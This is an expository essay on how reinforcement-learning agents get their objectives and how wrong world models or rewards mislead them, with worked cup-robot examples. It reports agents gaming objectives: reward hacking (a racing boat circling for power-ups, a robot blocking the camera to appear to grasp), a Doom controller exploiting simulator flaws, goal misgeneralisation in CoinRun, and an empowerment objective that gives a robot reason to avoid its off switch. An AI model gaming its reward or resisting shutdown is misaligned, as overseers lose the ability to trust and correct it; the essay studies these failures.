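An agent that treats a written reward as evidence still gets its prior from a designer. Other agents seem to depend less on people, and are possible counterexamples to the claim that designers supply the objective. Some compute rewards from their own prediction errors, others choose goals to practise, and in some recent systems a language model writes the reward function.

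Suppose the cup robot gets 3 points for leaving a cup upside down in the sink. The points come from a rule that rewards any arrangement of cups the robot hasn't seen before, so nobody chose that particular reward. An engineer chose the rule because robots trained with it later learned other tasks quickly. This objective has three levels: the individual reward (3 points for this cup), the reward rule (novelty) and the selection criterion (learning other tasks quickly). Whether the robot supplies its own objective can depend on which level is meant.

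### Curiosity and the noisy television

In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent wherever its world model predicts badly. The agent then seeks out what it can't yet predict, and the new experience improves the model. The reward is intrinsic because it depends on the agent's own learning instead of on success at an outside task.

The best-known modern version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by Deepak Pathak and colleagues. Errors in raw pixels would reward the agent for watching shadows or leaves, so the module measures errors in learned features φ. To learn these features, an inverse model guesses which action a led from state s to state s'. Shadows don't help with that guess, so the features tend to leave them out. A forward model then predicts the next features, and its error is the reward:

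φ̂(s') = f(φ(s), a)

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖²

Here η sets the size of the reward. (*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023), which writes out the same module, prints the reward without the square. The version here matches the forward model's loss.)

In *Fast Concept Mapping* (2021), an agent learned to find its way through a simulated tower when its only reward came from the errors of a curiosity module. If the agent stayed in one room, the module soon predicted everything there and the rewards stopped, so the agent learned to go through doors and up to new floors. The researchers chose this reward rule, including its weights of 0.8 for errors in guessing the action and 0.2 for errors in predicting the next state. The tower also suited the rule, because its builders had put the new sights behind doors. In a kitchen, the same rule might teach a robot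 to smash cups, since the shards land differently every time.

Researchers call this problem the noisy television. Suppose a screen shows a black pixel (0) or a white one (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. With η at 2, the agent earns 0.25 at every step while it watches, but the reward for pushing a cup shrinks as the model learns how cups move. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that switched the channel at random. The agent then learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly. The inverse model doesn't prevent this, because a change of channel is good evidence of which action the agent took.

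Schmidhuber's own remedy, from 1991, was to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in the model's error:

r = error before learning − error after learning

If the model first predicts 0.9 for the random pixel, its average squared error is 0.41. Learning to predict 0.5 reduces this to 0.25, so the agent receives a reward of 0.16 and then nothing more. Learning progress is harder to measure than error, though, because the agent has to compare two versions of its model on the same experience. Learning progress can also be zero for a skill that is only temporarily too hard.

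### Seeking disagreement between models

Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets round the television in another way. It trains several models f₁ to f_K on the same experience and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ:

r(s, a) = average over k of (f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a))²

Here f̄ is the mean prediction. If five models predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the random pixel, the reward is 0.04. With more experience they all predict 0.5, and the reward falls to zero even though the pixel is still just as random. The M³ agent's exploration bonus works on the same principle.

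An agent also makes better use of its world model when it seeks disagreement rather than prediction error. It can compute prediction error only after it has seen what happened, but it can compute disagreement inside an imagined rollout. So when Plan2Explore's models make different predictions about a place it has never visited, it can plan a route there.

Plan2Explore first explored without a task, then received reward functions for simulated robot tasks and trained policies for them in its world model. Sekar and colleagues report that it almost matched an agent that had the task rewards from the start. The agent determined where disagreement was high, but people chose to reward disagreement and judged that choice by how well it prepared the agent for tasks they had also chosen.

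### Empowerment

An agent can also seek control over what happens to it. Empowerment measures this control as the largest amount of information that the agent's action A can carry about its next observation O:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

The maximum is across all probability distributions over actions. If three actions lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same observation.

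Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, computed empowerment for a small maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. The agent can't leave an arm once it has entered, so its empowerment there is 0. After it visits the cue, each of the three actions has a different, known result, and empowerment rises to 1.585 bits.

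These figures depend on what the researchers counted as an observation. A standard software version of the maze also records the agent's position, which makes 24 observations possible. Left and right then look different from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built their simpler maze partly for this reason.

Empowerment as an objective ranks outcomes without referring to any task, and the ranking may not suit the robot's owner. Suppose the cup robot looks one step ahead. While it holds a full cup, it can set the cup down, drop it or pour out the tea, which gives the robot 1.585 bits of empowerment. Once the cup is on the shelf, the robot can only leave it or pick it up, which gives 1 bit. The robot would therefore hold on to the cup. Switching the robot off would reduce its empowerment to zero, so the objective would also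 give it an unintended reason to avoid the switch.

### Active inference and preferred observations

Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience, has no separate reward function. The agent's model includes a probability distribution P̃ over observations, which gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

average of ln P̃(o) + expected information gain

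The agent minimises the negative of this quantity, which is called the expected free energy. The information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about hidden states, so the formula includes curiosity.

Suppose P̃ is 0.78 for cheese, 0.02 for a shock and 0.1 for each of the two possible cues. Entering an arm at once scores (ln 0.78 + ln 0.02)/2, or about −2.08, and provides no information that the agent could use later. Visiting the cue scores ln 0.1 (−2.30) plus ln 2 (0.69) for learning which of two equally likely arms holds the cheese, a total of −1.61. The agent therefore visits the cue and then goes to the cheese. Wilson and colleagues limited their agent to looking one step ahead, so information was its only reason to choose the cue.

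If one swaps the probabilities of cheese and shock in P̃(o), the agent still visits the cue first but then goes to the shock. Like a reward function, ln P̃(o) assigns a number to every observation, and one can turn any reward R(o) into such a distribution by making P̃(o) proportional to exp(R(o)). Wilson and colleagues chose the agent's preference for cheese. Active inference is a weaker counterexample than curiosity to the idea that designers supply the objective, because people set the preferences one by one and the agent works out only the value of information.

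### Goals for practice

Some agents choose states to reach and then practise reaching them. In the Leiden University thesis *Enhancing autonomy and efficiency in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, Zhao Yang (2025) studies such agents in a setting where nobody returns the robot to its starting point after each attempt. The agents get no reward from the environment and no human demonstrations.

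An existing agent called PEG plans in its world model to find a goal g from which exploration would be most valuable. One policy travels to g, and a second then explores from there. The exploring policy's reward is the disagreement between several models, as in Plan2Explore. The travelling policy trains in imagination with the reward

r(s, g) = −d(s, g)

where d is a learned estimate of how many actions it takes to get from s to g. PEG therefore generates its own goals, and it learns the measure of success from its own rollouts.

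When Zhao Yang and colleagues had PEG control a simulated four-legged robot, it explored the whole arena evenly. Much of this practice was irrelevant to the test, which was to walk from the centre to one corner. Their agent, MoReFree, also often tries to reach the test goals and the starting states. When it practises inside its world model, 10% of its goals are test goals, 10% are starting states, and 80% are random states from its past experience. MoReFree and a version of PEG adapted to this setting both outperformed earlier methods on seven of eight tasks, and MoReFree outperformed PEG on the three hardest.

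MoReFree is a more useful agent than PEG because people supplied more of its goals. An agent that sets its own goals can choose from far more tasks than its owner cares about. If a robot meant to handle cups chose freely among all the arrangements of a kitchen, it might become good at something its owner doesn't need, such as balancing spoons.

### Rewards written by language models

In the next group of systems, designers also let the system write the reward function. In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model reads a description of a robot task and writes a batch of reward functions as code. The system trains a policy with each function, keeps the function whose policy does best, and asks the language model to improve on it.

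Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, replace this step-by-step improvement with Monte Carlo tree search. Each node of the tree holds a reward function, the reasoning behind it and the results of training with it. The search picks a promising node, and the language model revises that function. It can add or remove a term, change the weights, borrow from other successful functions, reason about the path of earlier revisions or try something quite different. The system then trains a policy with the new function and passes the result back up the tree. Formally, it looks for the reward function R that maximises

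F(policy trained with R)

where F is a score for the finished policy, such as its success rate or a simulated animal's forward speed.

One of the test tasks is to swing a cup with two robot hands. Early in the search, the language model added a reward based on the distance to the cup's handle. It later added penalties for spinning and then for sudden movement, without being told that any of these factors matter. The last version of the reward performed well.

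On seven simulated tasks, Gao and colleagues scored the methods on a scale where 0 is the result of using F itself as the reward and 1 is the result of using an expert-written reward function. With GPT-4o writing the reward functions, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. These averages overstate the usual advantage because the experts' reward hardly worked on a cabinet-opening task. It scored 0.11 against 0.04 for F, so RF-Agent's score of 0.79 counts as 10.7 on the scale. Without that task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19. RF-Agent still matched or beat the experts on every task, but it required training a policy for each of up to 80 candidate functions.

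RF-Agent refutes the claim that people must write the reward function, but not the claim that they must supply the selection criterion, F, because F comes with each task. A language model could write F too, but the system would then need a way to tell a good F from a bad one.

An agent can also adjust its reward rule as it learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a method in which the agent designs its own reward signals, without an expert, to learn faster when the original reward is rare. The original reward still defines the task, so the agent's signals serve more as a learning aid than as a new objective.

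### SIMA 2's tasks and scores

SIMA 2, the successor to the Google DeepMind agent that acted inside Genie 3, goes further by generating tasks as well as rewards. The agent is a modified Gemini model that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. According to the SIMA Team's technical report, *SIMA 2* (2025), a second Gemini model watches the game and proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current state. A third scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts.

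The team tried this in ASKA, a survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. They first measured improvement on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them, while later versions succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. Gemini gave the scores both in training and in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly.

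In a separate, more convincing test, the team let Gemini choose the practice tasks, then had people instruct the trained agent to work through the game's sequence of inventions. The trained agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. In Genie 3, practice in generated city scenes also raised the agent's scores on most tasks in generated natural scenes, where it hadn't practised.

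Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), says that the agent can improve on failed tasks "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This fairly describes the practice itself, which follows initial training on human demonstrations, but people chose the objective. The technical report shows that they wrote the scoring instructions, which reward an attempt for finishing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences between pairs of attempts. They also told Gemini, which set the tasks, to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game ASKA. To serve that goal, Gemini set extra practice with the crafting menu, where the agent was weak at first.

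### Rewards found by search and evolution

Evolution suggests a way to remove the designer from the reward rule altogether. Animals find food and water rewarding, and no engineer arranged this. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a definition. Let h be the whole life history of an agent that learns with reward function r in an environment E, and let F(h) be its fitness. The optimal reward function is

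r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over the environments E

The agent never sees F. It learns from r, and the search compares reward functions by how fit they make the agent.

In their first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water earns no fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one was best:

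| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal therefore loses 0.04 more reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because animals with a very strong reward for drinking neglected to eat. As with RF-Agent, the measure of success was a poor reward to learn from, and the search found a better one that nobody had written. Singh and colleagues still chose the fitness function, the learning method, the environments and the range of rewards to try.

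*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) selects agents' rewards through simulated birth and death, so the only criterion is survival and reproduction. This makes it the strongest counterexample so far. When food was scarcer and moved from time to time, the agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. When there was too much food, evolution stopped. The researchers influenced which rewards evolved by changing the food supply in the world they built, without stating a preference for any of them.

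In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that curiosity and empowerment "merely replace one human-designed objective with another" and so give an agent no goals of its own. Tracing the objective further back leads to a regress. One can explain a reward by the body's need to keep its temperature or blood sugar within bounds, and explain those bounds by evolution. But evolution already requires something that maintains and copies itself.

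Hamidi and Deacon think the regress ends in thermodynamics. Their model is a set of chemicals that speed up one another's production and also produce the material for a container around them. The container keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, and it would decay without them. Such a system can fail by its own standard, because it stops existing if it stops maintaining itself. Hamidi and Deacon say they haven't shown how a process like this would arise in a brain, and it is even less clear how to build one into a robot. An engineer who did so would still have chosen the robot's objective, which would be to maintain itself, and the robot's owner might want it to do something else, such as shelve cups.

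An agent could rewrite its reward rule, but it would need a criterion for preferring the new rule to the old one, and choosing that criterion would require another. The same is true of people. Nobody chooses to find sugar sweet, and a person who decides to value something new does so for reasons that depend on what they valued before. If "supplying its own objective" means choosing at every level, with nothing given in advance, no agent or person can do it. An objective that came from outside may therefore still be the agent's own. In current AI systems, though, identifiable people chose the initial objective, and they could have chosen differently.

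### Silver and Sutton's proposals

David Silver and Richard Sutton's essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human data and judgments. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network would choose and weight such measurements, and the user's feedback would train that network. Each reward would come from the environment through a learned rule, and the user's satisfaction would determine which rule the network learned. Silver and Sutton want to remove people's guesses about which actions are good, but they keep people's judgment of the results.

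Sutton's OaK architecture, which he presented in 2025, lets an agent invent subproblems. OaK stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a learned way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, such as the cup's handle facing the gripper, and learns an option that brings the feature about. It then learns a model of what the option leads to, so that it can plan with whole options instead of single movements. In Sutton's earlier work on such subproblems, the score for an option is roughly

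rewards on the way + estimated value of the final state + bonus for the feature

Suppose turning the handle towards the gripper takes two steps with a reward of −1 each, the resulting state has a value of 5, and the bonus is 3. The option scores −2 + 5 + 3 = 6. A rougher turn takes one step but spills the tea, which adds a reward of −20, so it scores −1 − 20 + 5 + 3 = −13 even if the final state is equally valuable. The main reward therefore limits how the agent solves the problems it sets itself. OaK takes that reward as given, as does the rest of Sutton's work.

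### Where the claim holds

The table shows what settles each level. The last two rows describe proposals.

| System | Individual rewards or tasks | Reward rule | Selection criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, Plan2Explore | The agent's errors or its models' disagreement | Researchers | Researchers |
| Empowerment | The agent's control over its observations | Researchers | Researchers |
| Active inference | Researchers' preferences, plus the agent's information gain | Researchers | Researchers |
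| MoReFree | Mostly the agent, with some goals from researchers | Researchers | Success at researchers' test goals |
| RF-Agent | The written code | A language model | A score that comes with the task |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini | Gemini, with researchers' instructions | Human preferences and progress in the game |
| Hungry and thirsty animal | The animal's state | An automatic search | Researchers' fitness function |
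| Simulated birth and death | Events in the agent's life | Evolution | Survival in a world that researchers built |
| Era of Experience | Measurements from the environment | A learned network | The user's feedback |
| OaK | The agent's subproblems, under a main reward | Designers | Designers |

Designers mostly don't supply individual rewards and tasks, and they didn't supply the reward rule in RF-Agent or in either evolutionary experiment. They did set the selection criterion in every system built so far, although only indirectly in the birth-and-death simulation. The world model doesn't supply the criterion in any of these systems. Curiosity comes closest to an exception because it computes the reward from the model's errors, but someone still had to decide that the agent should seek errors out. A different designer could use the same errors as a penalty to keep a robot in situations its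 model predicts well.

### Goals that nobody specified

The opposite objection is that designers don't fully control the objective even when they supply the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully but pursuing the wrong goal.

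This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward is correct. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so which one the agent learned depended on the network and on how training worked. The cup robot could have the same problem if its shelf was always beside the window. Carrying cups to the window would earn full reward, and someone would have to move the shelf to find out which goal the robot had learned.

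Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a more general reason not to equate the reward with the agent's goal. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = η × A × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here A is the advantage, which is computed from the reward, and η is the step size. The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the computation that led to the action. It isn't an input to the policy, which keeps working after training ends and the rewards stop. Turner concludes that one shouldn't assume a trained agent wants reward, though he allows that some might.

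Training in varied enough situations could remove most of the alternatives. If the shelf is in a different place every day, carrying cups to the window no longer earns reward. This works for every coincidence the designers think to break, but a capable agent will meet situations they didn't foresee. A world model could help by generating kitchens with the shelf elsewhere. But if it learned from recordings in which the shelf is always by the window, it may generate only kitchens like those.

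Turner's argument applies best to policies, including actors that train in imagination as Dreamer's does. A planner, by contrast, uses the reward when it chooses an action. If engineers wrote the cup robot's reward as a function of the distance between cup and shelf, the planner will look for plans that take the cup to the shelf, wherever the shelf is. But if the planner uses a learned reward model, that model has the same ambiguity and may have learned to give high rewards to cups beside windows. The value estimates and move probabilities in MuZero's search can carry over wrong associations in the same way.

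In CoinRun, the agent's goal of reaching the right-hand end came from the reward, the training levels and the way the network tends to generalise. Designers have some control over all three, but they can't work out the resulting goal from the reward function. The designers of CoinRun supplied the reward but didn't choose this goal, and the agent didn't choose it either, at least not by comparing it with other goals and preferring it.

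## What happens when the model or the reward is wrong

An agent can pursue the goal its designers intended and still fail because its world model is wrong about how to reach it. The best-known example is the Doom experiment in *World Models*. The conference version of that paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), reports the same results.

In the task, the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a recurrent network to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller entirely in the environment this network simulated.

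In early tests, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. It could also move in ways that put out fireballs as they began to form. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could read the network's whole internal state, as if a player could read the game engine's memory. It could therefore steer the network into situations that the recordings didn't cover, where the predictions were wrong.

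To fix this, they made the simulated game more random. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the network samples from its possible predictions. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
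| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller was almost perfect in the model, but in the real game it scored slightly below the 210 that random play gets. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model, because the simulated fireballs were harder to dodge than real ones. A higher temperature made the simulation too hard to learn from. Finding the right temperature required testing in the real game, because the setting with the highest score in the model had the lowest score in the real game.

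*World Models* reports that at the lowest temperature the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the network can't switch from predicting no fireball to predicting one. The controller trained there therefore had no reason to learn to dodge. Calling this "cheating" overstates what it did, since it didn't have to find a flaw.

Modern video models are far better, but policies still go wrong in them. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that objects in generated videos still appear, vanish or deform in ways that violate physics. In *PlayWorld* (2026), several policies fine-tuned in baseline models drifted into actions that earned a high reward in the model but made little or no sense in reality. Even small errors about depth or contact can decide whether a grasp counts as a success, so training can raise the success rate in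 the model while lowering it on the robot.

### Why search finds the errors

The cup robot can make the same kind of mistake with a single wrong prediction. Suppose its model gives a push a 0.9 chance of shelving the cup and a 0.02 chance of spilling it, when the real chances are 0.5 and 0.3. With the owner's first reward function, the predicted return is

0.9 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) + 1 × (−1) = 7.6

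The true return from pushing the cup is −2. Grasping is worth 5 both in the model and in reality, but the model predicts a higher return for pushing, so the robot pushes the cup and earns 7 points less on average than it would by grasping.

A planner is more likely than a random choice to select a plan whose return the model overestimates, because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true return of 5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted return will be about 8.2 on average, compared with about 6.5 if there were only ten plans. The predictions are right on average across all the plans, but they tend to be too high for the chosen plan, and searching more plans increases the overestimate.

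### How errors build up over a rollout

Errors also grow with time, since each prediction becomes the input for the next one. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits the damage. It bounds the gap between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality, given how wrong the model can be about a single step. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend a later version of the lemma to agents that learn the reward as well as the transitions. (LeCun is one of the co-authors.) Their bound is

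|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here J is the policy's real return and Ĵ is its return in the model. ε_rew is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest error in any predicted next state. Each L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much an output can change per unit change in its input. L_f applies to the next state, L_r to the reward and L_π to the policy's action.

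Take γ = 0.9, L_π = 0.25 and L_f = L_r = 0.8, and suppose the model misplaces the cup by one unit at the first step. The policy reacts to the wrong position, so its action may be off by 0.25. State and action together are then off by 1.25, which puts the next state off by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The old error survives in full, and the model adds a new one. After t steps the state may be off by t units, and with these constants the reward may be off by t as well. The discounted total is

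0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 3 + … = 90

An error of one unit in the reward model repeats at every step without growing, so its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With these constants, an equally large error in the transitions can do nine times as much damage.

If L_f rises from 0.8 to 0.85, the multiplier rises from 90 to about 206, and above 0.89 the bound no longer applies. This is a serious restriction for a robot that handles objects. When a cup stands near the edge of a shelf, moving it a millimetre can make it fall, so no moderate value of L_f describes what happens. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

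Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 small test cases. It held in all of them, and in a few the real gap came within 0.1% of it. But the typical gap was about 29 times smaller than the bound in one group of tests and 286 times smaller in the other, so the bound is more useful for comparing sources of error than for predicting how badly a particular robot will do.

One such comparison is how to divide a budget between recordings of transitions and reward labels. At the best split, the last pound spent on either one lowers the bound by the same amount. If errors shrink as a power of the number of samples, with exponent α for transitions and β for rewards, this gives

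N_dyn / N_rew = (α / β) × [γL_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))] × (c_rew / c_dyn) × (ε_dyn / ε_rew)

where N is the number of samples and c the cost of one. In a synthetic control task, Timor and colleagues measured exponents of 0.11 and 0.96. Ten times as much data cut the transition error by only 22% but the reward error by 89%, probably because a reward is a single number and a state is many. With these exponents and the constants above, the first two factors multiply to about 1. If a reward label costs ten times as much as a transition and the remaining errors are equal, the robot should record about ten transitions for every label.

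The rule can't determine the split by itself, because it uses the remaining errors, which depend on the split. The factor in square brackets was also much too large in practice. In one group of tests, it typically made the recommended ratio about 2,000 times the best one. Replacing the constants with the measured effect of model errors on the return typically brought the prediction within about 6% of the best ratio, but such measurements may be impractical for a large system.

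### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Reward labels can be wrong at random or in a consistent direction, and only random mistakes average out. Timor and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm that makes actions more likely according to the return that followed them. Independent noise with an average of zero leaves the expected policy update unchanged. It makes individual updates more erratic, but this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts K grows. A consistent bias adds a term that doesn't shrink:

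average squared error of the update = V / K + ‖∇B‖²

V is the variance for a single rollout, B is the total bias the policy is expected to collect, and ∇B is the direction in which changing the policy would increase B. If V is 100 and ‖∇B‖² is 4, the error is 5 with 100 rollouts and 4.01 with 10,000, and no number of rollouts can bring it below 4.

Suppose a judge gives two points too many whenever the cup stands near the window. Training will push the robot to put the cup there, and more practice won't correct the error. If the judge instead gives two extra points at every step, and all rollouts have the same fixed length, the error does no harm because the robot's actions can't change how many extra points it gets.

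When raters make random mistakes, the best value comes from the rater with the lowest cost per label multiplied by noise variance. A careful rater who costs 3 and has a variance of 1 is therefore better value than a quick one who costs 1 and has a variance of 4, because the products are 3 and 4. But a learned reward model gives the same cup in the same place the same wrong score every time, so most of its errors are bias rather than random noise.

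### Two kinds of reversal

A prediction can be wrong without affecting any decision. If the model overrated every action by 3 points, the cup robot would still grasp. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines model exploitation by how policies are ranked, rather than by the size of the error. The definition follows the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In the table, π and π′ are two policies, T and T̂ are the real and learned transitions, and R and R̂ are the intended and written rewards.

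| | Model exploitation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both comparisons | The reward function | The transitions |
| In reality, or as intended | J_T(π) > J_T(π′) | J_R(π) > J_R(π′) |
| In the model, or as written | J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π) | J_R̂(π′) > J_R̂(π) |
| Cup robot in reality, or as intended | Grasp 5, push −2 | Grasp 5, push −2 |
| Cup robot in the model, or as written | Grasp 5, push 7.6 | Grasp −2, push 0 |

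In the reward-hacking column, an engineer has mistakenly installed the hurried owner's reward function for an owner who does mind spills. Skalse and colleagues mention two actual cases of reward hacking. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course, and a robot placed itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object.

*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation more loosely, as finding misjudged transitions that give artificially high returns. The stricter definition leaves out some failures. For example, a Doom model in which no monster ever fires gives every policy the same score. A controller trained in it is useless, but the model isn't exploitable in the strict sense because it never reverses the ranking of two policies.

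### When a reversal is unavoidable

Skalse and colleagues asked when a simplified reward is safe to optimise. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two clean. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks any two of the eight possible sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

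That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, while another cleans only the kitchen. The written reward ranks the first policy higher, at 0.5 to 0, but the owner prefers the second, at 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all the available policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result applies when the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in its action probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for transition models. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

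One can picture policies as points on a map and return as height, with one landscape for the true return and another for the predicted return. If the two slopes differ in direction at some point, a small step from there can lead uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, which makes the policies at its start and end a reversed pair. Preventing this would require the slopes to point the same way everywhere, and then both landscapes would rank all policies alike. The result also holds among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, so an agent can't avoid the problem by considering only good policies.

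If the agent has only a finite list of policies, a different but unhackable reward always exists, apart from some degenerate cases. Transition models have no such guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample, a task with three policies in which no two possible transition models differ in how they rank the policies. The counterexample is harmless because even an incorrect model gives the correct ranking.

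These theorems prove that a reversed pair exists, but the difference may be tiny and training may never come across it. Skalse and colleagues stress this themselves. Their definition also counts policies that the true reward favours and the written one doesn't, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, which they point out the robot is very unlikely to learn. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard for an unhackable reward "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a low true reward should count as hacking only if the written reward was a reasonable substitute in the first place. Experiments are a better guide to how often hacking happens. When Pan and colleagues optimised deliberately imperfect rewards in 2022, hacking occurred in five of nine settings. In some, the true reward rose at first and then suddenly collapsed while the written reward kept rising.

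Any reversal caused by model exploitation can be reproduced as reward hacking, by combining the right model with a suitably wrong reward. This reward is again a difference in visit counts, here the worse policy's counts minus those of the truly better one. For the cup robot, it is positive for pushing and negative for grasping. But some reversals caused by a wrong reward cannot be reproduced with a wrong model. Suppose an owner wants the robot to wave its left arm, but the written reward is given for commands to the right arm. No wrong model of the kitchen could produce this mistake, because the reward depends only on the command and not on what follows.

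### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when large ones are impossible. A reversal counts as larger than ε if the real environment prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes of any action. For the robot's mistake about pushing, δ is half of 0.4 + 0.28 + 0.12, or 0.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal is larger than ε as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

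H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11, which allows a discount of about 0.91. A simpler, slightly stricter rule keeps the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here. Planning ten times as far therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps. At that horizon, δ would have to be about 0.000009 to rule out reversals larger than 1. If designers tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return, δ can be about 0.0003. No one can check a video model to that standard in every situation. The formula covers the worst case, and DreamerV3 evidently works well without meeting that standard, but a designer who wants a guarantee would need a very short horizon and therefore a lower discount, which also changes the task.

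### Remedies for a wrong model

A less drastic measure is to keep the discount but shorten the rollouts. If a model makes a serious mistake at 2% of steps, a 16-step rollout like DreamerV3's has a 72% chance of containing none, compared with 13% for a 100-step rollout. MBPO also uses short rollouts, starting from recorded states. With shorter rollouts, however, the critic's errors replace some of the model's, and the policy gets little practice in situations far from any recording.

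An ensemble of several models can indicate where predictions are unreliable. Plan2Explore seeks out such places, but an agent that has to perform well without collecting more data can avoid them instead. MOPO, a method from 2020 for static datasets, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error, computed from an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the ensemble's three models predict returns of 9, 7.6 and 2 for pushing the cup, and 5.2, 5 and 4.8 for grasping it. The averages, 6.2 and 5, favour pushing. If the penalty is the standard deviation of the predictions and λ is 1, the score for pushing drops to about 3.2 and the score for grasping to 4.8, so the robot grasps. With λ at 0.3, it would push.

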